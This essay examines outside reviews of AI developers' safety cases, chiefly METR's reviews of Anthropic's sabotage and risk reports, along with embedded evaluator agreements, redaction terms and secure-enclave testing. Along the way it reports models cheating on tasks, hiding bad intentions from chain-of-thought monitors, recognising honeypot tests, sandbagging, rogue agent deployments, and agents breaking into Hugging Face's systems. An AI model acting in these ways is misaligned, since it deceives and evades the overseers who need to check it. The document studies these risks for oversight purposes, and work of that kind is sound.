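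The most useful result came from a follow-up question about whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A model penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it, which would make its chain of thought less trustworthy for monitoring.

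METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but disagreed significantly with Anthropic's argument on three points. It thought Opus 4 could pursue bad goals almost instinctively, without spelling out its reasoning. It thought the model might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic claimed. And it said Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that some kinds of sabotage, including corrupting training data, were too complicated for the model.

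An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response. Anthropic's evidence included an estimate, which METR couldn't check directly, of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown between versions.

### Two reviews of the case for Claude Opus 4.6

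In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6, this time covering eight routes to catastrophe. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March. The reviewers again saw the unredacted report and a draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and raised two major objections to the argument.

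The first concerned Anthropic's tests for misalignment. Many used artificial situations, including honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise such situations as artificial, and said the results were hard to interpret unless Anthropic studied how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour. METR also had its own evidence that the tests had missed some bad behaviour. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it warned that it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

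The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of them had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that they might have felt pressured. Even if the final answers are taken at face value, zero out of 16 is compatible with about 17% of such employees holding the opposite view, by the same calculation that applies to a run of clean tests. The survey also measured employees' opinions about the model, which may be wrong.

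Private exchanges with Anthropic had mixed effects on METR's confidence. In one case, Anthropic told METR that the report's experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at covert sabotage than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

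Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's comments. METR then published, alongside its original review, an updated version that omitted two significant issues and six minor ones.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different argument about the same model. Anthropic had claimed in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic again gave METR some non-public material for the review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the argument relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey.

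METR criticized Anthropic more harshly than it had in March, because it didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It found the survey too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could take over research completely. It pointed out that AI might speed up research a great deal before then, and that this could be dangerous too.

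METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of what had happened since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

### Four companies at once

Reviews of single models can miss a company's most powerful systems, which it may use internally for months before release, or never release. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR announced a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a report on the industry.

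METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the first of these. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also used its own tests, public research and the results of a separate exercise inside Anthropic that looked for ways around the company's safeguards.

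METR asked whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to find and shut them down. It expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

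Here METR was making its own case about risk, and the companies supplied much of the evidence. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could have left the exercise without the public knowing until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company with alarming results could therefore have kept itself out of the report, so readers can't infer much about a company that doesn't appear in it.

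METR said openly that its need for good relationships affected the work. It sometimes left out unflattering points because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the conclusion, and it tried to avoid prominent comparisons between the companies, but it stood by its findings. The report is reasonable evidence about the four companies as a group in early 2026, but a poor guide to which of them was safest.

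### The August 2026 report and a lighter review

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release.

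Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions when the company checked the text. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

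METR's agreement in October meant less than its agreement in March, because Anthropic was now making the weaker claim that risk was "low" and METR had looked at less evidence. Anthropic again cited its experience with earlier models as reassurance, although METR had objected in March that Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 for that to be strong evidence. Anthropic's August report does list as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which is close to what METR had been saying for a year.

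### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR looked much more deeply into another part of the August report, which concerns AI systems speeding up AI research. If they do, better systems could arrive sooner and speed up the research again, and dangerous abilities might appear before anyone had prepared for them. Outsiders can follow the models a company releases, but they can't easily see how quickly its internal models are improving.

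METR's staff worked on this question at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

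METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

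The strongest public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic has its own version of this index, which includes unreleased models. The results depend on how METR analysed it:

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
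| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A 1.9-fold increase means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to these tests less than its competitors do. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 better indicates how much the answer depends on METR's choices.

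Staff opinions also suggested that AI was speeding up development, but they are harder to use as evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were true of all the work that matters, the models should have been improving far faster than twice the old pace. Employees may be overestimating the benefit, or AI may speed up tasks that weren't holding the research back.

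METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. METR found no major obstacle that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information. uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's list of ways it could be wrong. For instance, the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

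According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and for the public version Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence supports an estimate of two, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

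### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, covers the part of the August report on this risk. It draws on the private version of the report and the data from the 11-week investigation. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold.

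The two views are compatible, since an early warning is meant to prompt action before the danger is high. But they conflict with what Anthropic had told the public. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's public report said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

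KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Only a reviewer with both versions of the report could have made that comparison, and a reader of the public one alone would have had no reason to think the company was so close to two.

The total speed-up differs from the speed-up caused by AI, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. If the pace instead tripled, with the same share due to AI, AI multiplied it by about 2.1. (This is a rough calculation from METR's October figures, not METR's own estimate for July.) Both cases are within the range METR considered believable, so AI's true multiplier could be above or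 below a threshold of two.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the published review. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the larger assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it still didn't treat the threshold as crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that, after METR's findings, the company couldn't be confident it was still below the threshold. He concedes that METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, but says the two models are reasonably close in ability.

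### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still considering the pros and cons.

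The safety part of this defence is plausible, because if faster AI research is dangerous, a detailed explanation of how to achieve it could be too. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A reader can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for business reasons. The argument is also stronger for withholding techniques than for withholding results. For example, a competitor would learn little from a firm statement about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

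McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its scaling policy and what new safety measures it was taking. A clear answer on the threshold would help, but if Anthropic bases it on the evidence it redacted from METR's report, outsiders will have another conclusion they can't check.

### Does agreement mean the argument is sound?

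In its reviews, METR has agreed with companies that the risk was low without finding their arguments convincing. A company can truthfully announce that METR reviewed its risk report and agreed with its conclusion, but many readers will take this to mean that METR was also convinced by the argument.

In March, METR wrote that its confidence in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 came partly from the model's weeks of public use without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. Anthropic's original argument, completed by February 11, didn't include that evidence. METR was reporting what it believed given everything it knew, including what it had learned elsewhere.

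The ratings in the same review make the difference visible. METR rated 15 claims on the quality of Anthropic's reasoning and, separately, on whether it agreed:

| Quality of reasoning | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Significant issues | 2 | 5 | 1 |

METR found significant problems with the reasoning for eight of the claims but still agreed or mostly agreed with seven of them, including the main conclusion that risk was very low. It didn't consider any of the problems serious enough to overturn that conclusion, so its position is consistent. But someone who saw only the "agree" column would miss more than half of the criticism.

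An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is not low. The reviewer considers the company's evidence 1.5 times as likely if the risk is low as if it isn't, which reduces the 10% to about 7%. The model then spends several weeks in public use without trouble. The reviewer considers that four times as likely if the risk is low, so the chance falls to about 2%. The reviewer can honestly agree that the risk is low, although the company's argument accounts for only a small part of that confidence. If the reviewer had ignored the argument, the chance would still have fallen to about 3%.

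In its May review, METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. This is the most helpful statement in any of these reviews for a reader who wants to judge the argument, and other reviewers could easily include a similar one.

A company deciding whether to release a model has no experience from after its release to draw on. If METR had needed to accept or refuse Opus 4.6 before release, it would have had to rely much more on the survey of 16 employees and the tests that the model might have recognised. Opus 4.6's good record may also be weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe, even if Anthropic reuses the same argument for it.

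A few weeks without reported problems are better evidence against some dangers than others. If Opus 4.6 had often behaved destructively in ordinary use, somebody would probably have noticed. But a backdoor in Anthropic's code or a subtle flaw in its safety research might go undetected for months, and the company's customers couldn't see either. These were among the eight routes that the March review covered. A system like Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, won't have any public use to learn from. A reviewer would have to rely on the company's argument, its internal records and whatever tests the company allowed.

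## What outside reviewers may see and what they may publish

When a company keeps a model to itself, it also decides what outside reviewers can examine. One reviewer may get only a chat window, while another may see nearly everything the company's own safety staff can see. A reviewer's agreement with the company usually also determines how much of the reviewer's findings the public can read.

### What each kind of access can answer

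The simplest kind of access is permission to send a model messages and read its replies. Without it, a reviewer can't find out how the model handles tests its developer didn't write. Anyone can query a released model, but only the developer can offer access to an unreleased one. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. For some tests, OpenAI also agrees not to store the testers' messages. Stored messages could end up in the training data of a later model, which would then do well on the tests because it had been trained on them.

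A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. To find out, a reviewer needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer everything. OpenAI gave a panel of experts such a version when assessing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts tried their own biology scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. The scores are opinions, but they cover whole tasks, which exam questions can't.

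When a model fails a test, its chain of thought may show what its answer doesn't, which is whether it was unable to do the task or chose to fail. OpenAI says access to the chain of thought let outside assessors identify sandbagging and scheming that they might otherwise have been unable to find. The chain of thought is less useful if training has taught the model to leave out its bad intentions, and a reviewer needs the training records to check for that.

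A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. A reviewer can compare checkpoints to work out when a bad behaviour first appeared, and so which stage of training probably caused it. This only requires being able to send messages to each checkpoint. A reviewer who has the weights can also train the model further or study its internal activity, for example to see whether it recognises a test without mentioning it.

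Training data can show whether the developer rewarded the bad behaviour, perhaps by accident. Searching this data was one of the main reasons the AI agent succeeded in the hidden-objective experiment. The public normally learns little about training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero on disclosing how it acquired the data for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had described its sources only in general terms, such as public information on the internet and material from partners.

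Internal records help a reviewer find out whether a model misbehaved while company staff were using it. A month of outside testing can't recreate a year of daily use. But a lack of alarms in those records is reassuring only if the monitoring can detect misbehavior, so reviewers also need to test the monitoring. METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026 and, with the nonprofit Redwood Research, at OpenAI in October. Each exercise took three weeks and found new vulnerabilities.

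To learn what a company's records leave out, a reviewer has to talk to employees. "They help you find your blind spots," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers and conversations with key employees. A company can check and edit a written answer before sending it, while an employee speaking privately may mention doubts that the official version left out.

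Reviewers also need enough time to use their access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face's systems, and two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

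### The agreements of late 2026

Until that autumn, most outside testers worked on a particular model for a limited time, often remotely. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Evaluators in the top tier also get access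 close to an employee's. METR's six-person team was the only evaluator in this tier at the time of the announcement.

The METR team has company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, but customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the network that holds the weights) remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question really depends on them.

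OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of what OpenAI and the assessors have said about them. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
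- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

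| Reviewer | Timing | What it may examine | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Announced October 15 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, apart from the three exclusions | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others |
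| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI approves in advance |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | On terms agreed with OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Findings to appear as the work goes on | Internal models and systems, including the models' internal activity | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

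The limits on Apollo's work affect what it can conclude. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, creates a security risk or contains intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data just because it might look bad. But if a model attempted subversion a week before the agreed period began, Apollo might never see the record. A finding of no subversion would therefore apply only to that period.

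Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it discovers. The work could make models safer, but it isn't designed to help outsiders judge OpenAI's safety claims.

### Has OpenAI provided the access it promised?

Altman said that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

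Von Arx pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of them seemed able to talk to staff. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts its team but isn't on the approved list. An employee who believed that a manager had hidden a bad test result would therefore have no private way to tell the assessors.

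Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, had been its technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He argued that auditors need the access of an employee "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". An auditor hired that way can answer the question in the contract but may never learn that a different question mattered more.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added in a statement to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

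This is a fair defence of a pilot. A narrow assignment with the right evidence can produce a firmer answer than six weeks of unfocused investigation inside a large company. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after their pilot, although they haven't settled the details. But none of this amounts to employee-like access, and Anthropic had already given METR something much closer to it a month earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but notes that the company presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

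### Approval before publication

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The excerpts show how much control a company can have over publication, even when it says it wants the results made public.

Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model lies about whether it has finished its work. One excerpt defines confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs and anything the tester creates by using them. The finding is therefore confidential even if the tester's report reveals nothing about how OpenAI built the model. If OpenAI releases the model before the planned publication date, the model no longer counts as non-public, but the tester still has to submit the report and get written approval.

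Another excerpt makes the terms of the contract confidential too, so a tester who signed it couldn't freely explain the restrictions to readers. A third lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, the company may already have replaced the model that a tester wanted to warn about. The same excerpt also lets researchers publish noncommercial work based on versions of the technology that OpenAI has released publicly.

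OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that came out after such reviews. An accuracy check is useful because outsiders can misunderstand an internal system. The excerpts contain no evidence that OpenAI has ever blocked an unfavourable report, but a tester who needed written approval would have had no right to publish one if OpenAI refused.

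Some newer agreements replace this approval with a right to redact. The reviewer decides what to publish, and the company can only require the reviewer to remove certain material. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

| Agreement | Right to publish | What the company can remove | If the reviewer disagrees |
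|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier | Only with approval | The whole report, by withholding approval | Still needs approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | Without approval | Material subject to redaction | Can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | No veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Can challenge redactions publicly without revealing what they cover |
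| OpenAI and Apollo | Two reports | Confidential material, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Controls its own report, but can't publish results about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Can appeal to executives and a board committee |

### When a redaction is reasonable

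A company has good reason to remove a password from a report, but much less reason to remove the number of times its monitoring failed. Most disputes are about information between these two cases, which can be both valuable intellectual property in the company's view and important evidence about risk.

Fixing the categories in advance prevents the company from inventing a new one after seeing an embarrassing result, but it doesn't guarantee that readers will see much. Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as commercial secrets, which are central to any study of how fast its models are improving. Redactions removed much of the best evidence from METR's November assessment, even though Anthropic had no veto over its conclusions.

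Apollo's agreement limits the reasons for a redaction, so OpenAI can't remove something just because it looks bad. Readers can't check whether OpenAI has kept to this because they don't see the missing passages, so it helps if someone else does. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still belongs to the organisation under review.

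The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction than a redaction. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and if that model is the most deceptive of all, the committee will receive the finding but the public report can't include it. Readers will know about the ban because Transluce has disclosed it, but they won't know whether anything important was left out because of it.

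Reviewers also have their own reasons to withhold material. According to a UK AISI summary, Canada's AI safety institute argues in a paper for as much transparency as possible, combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain a test's purpose and method but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. They would also keep some test questions private so that developers don't train on them. Reviewers can still publish how many questions they used, how they chose them and how often the model failed.

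### When an employee tells a reviewer something

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which Apollo calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring logs, Apollo can report the gap, subject to OpenAI's right to redact confidential material. If Apollo has no access to the logs, it must ask OpenAI for a formal statement. OpenAI might confirm the account, correct it or decline to answer. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

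The rule is useful because an engineer may be wrong or may know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a remark over lunch doesn't. But a reviewer who asks for the statement reveals to OpenAI what someone has said. If only a few people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could probably guess who it was, and employees who understand this may say less.

A company's refusal to confirm is hard for readers to interpret. The company may be hiding a failure, or it may be unwilling to make a legal commitment about something it can't verify. Apollo could reduce the ambiguity by reporting how many attestations it requested and how many it received, if its agreement allows that.

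### Telling readers about the limits

A reviewer who couldn't see something important should be able to say so. Otherwise readers may take "we found no evidence of sabotage" to mean that the reviewer looked everywhere. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That is a big change from the 2025 contract excerpt that made the terms themselves confidential.

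METR set out its own conditions on October 14, the day before Anthropic announced their arrangement. According to NDTV, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Timely publication matters because a company may release or replace a model while the two sides are still disputing the text. OpenAI's terms for Apollo fall furthest short of METR's proposal on private interviews.

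A shared standard would make these limits easier to compare. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes one, AEF-1. METR, whose staff contributed to it, says it covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report. If every evaluator did so, readers could easily see whether each had read raw chains of thought or only sent messages to the model.

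Evaluators already had a standard for outside evaluations in general, AEF-1, when OpenAI said that embedded evaluations had no standards. METR had mentioned AEF-1 a year earlier, in its progress report for November 2025, and Transluce thought it suitable for describing this evaluation. OpenAI may still be right that nobody has agreed on rules for outsiders who work inside a company for months.

Disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give a conclusion, but it doesn't replace missing evidence. A reviewer could meet every reporting requirement and still have seen too little to judge the risk, in which case it should say that it can't reach a conclusion.

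### Does deep access endanger secrets and security?

The argument for restricting access has four steps:

1. AI companies hold information that could do serious damage in the wrong hands.
2. A thorough review requires them to show some of it to outsiders.
3. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely.
4. The expected damage from a leak is greater than the benefit of the review.

Some of the information is dangerous. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer couldn't get the weights back. A detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help a less careful company. But much of what reviewers want is far less sensitive. A record showing that a monitor missed 12 of 40 attempts to evade it might embarrass the developer without helping a competitor build anything.

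How much outsiders need to see also depends on the question they are trying to answer. A reviewer may only need to send a model messages to find out whether it obeys a hidden instruction, but needs training records to find out whether training rewarded deception. The reviewer doesn't need to take those records away.

Giving more people access adds risk, though perhaps not much. Suppose 600 employees can already see some sensitive material and six reviewers join them. The expected number of leaks rises by 1% if a reviewer is as likely to leak as an employee, and by 10% if a reviewer is ten times as likely. This calculation leaves out the danger that a reviewer who works with several developers could carry secrets from one to another, even unintentionally.

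METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR, and limits who knows what (METR, 2026). Clubic reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

Evaluators are attractive targets for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The incidents support companies' concern about giving evaluators copies of secret material, but they are a weaker reason to stop evaluators from reading it on a company's own machines.

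The argument is weakest as a general rule in its final step, which weighs the damage against the benefit. For the weights of a highly capable model, a small chance of theft may well outweigh what a reviewer would learn from having a copy. For incident records, the benefit of access probably outweighs the risk. The company also isn't a neutral judge, because it would suffer much of the harm from a leaked trade secret, while the public would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous fault that nobody found. A company that considers mainly its own losses will therefore keep more secret than the public would want.

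### Letting reviewers test without taking anything away

The simplest safeguard is for reviewers to work on the company's own devices. Transluce's staff will use equipment that OpenAI provides on site, and METR's team uses laptops from Anthropic. The company can stop reviewers from copying files and record which ones they open. But the company may also be able to see which documents interest the reviewers and guess what they are about to report. An agreement could limit who may look at those records and when.

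A secure enclave offers more protection when neither side wants to reveal its material to the other. It is a protected part of a computer in which a program can work on data that even the machine's owner can't normally read. A test might proceed like this:

1. The developer and the reviewer agree on a program that will run the model on the reviewer's questions and calculate a score.
2. The enclave produces a signed statement containing a hash of the program it has loaded, and both sides check that this is the program they agreed on.
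3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the reviewer sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the score.

When a reviewer tests a model inside a secure enclave, the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train a later model on them, and the reviewer never holds the weights. The enclave can also report a hash of the weights, which lets the reviewer check later whether the developer released the same model. But security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, and both sides have to trust the company that made the hardware.

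Other software lets a reviewer ask questions about data without seeing it. With PySyft, a free tool from the nonprofit OpenMined, the reviewer writes an analysis and tests it on invented data with the same structure as the real data. The developer inspects the analysis, runs it on the real data and returns the approved result. A reviewer could use this method to count how often a company's monitoring flagged its AI agents without reading any employee's conversations.

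Even a simple result can reveal confidential information. If a reviewer learns that 214 of 1,000 conversations triggered an alarm, and then leaves one out and learns that 213 of the remaining 999 did, the reviewer knows that the missing conversation triggered an alarm. To protect the data, the developer can refuse questions that are too similar or add small random errors to the answers, but both measures make rare problems harder to study.

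These tools work best when the reviewer already knows what to ask. In Anthropic's test with planted saboteurs, for example, a researcher had to read individual transcripts to find what the automated summary had missed, which a system that returned only totals would not have allowed. An enclave also cannot replace a conversation with a worried employee.

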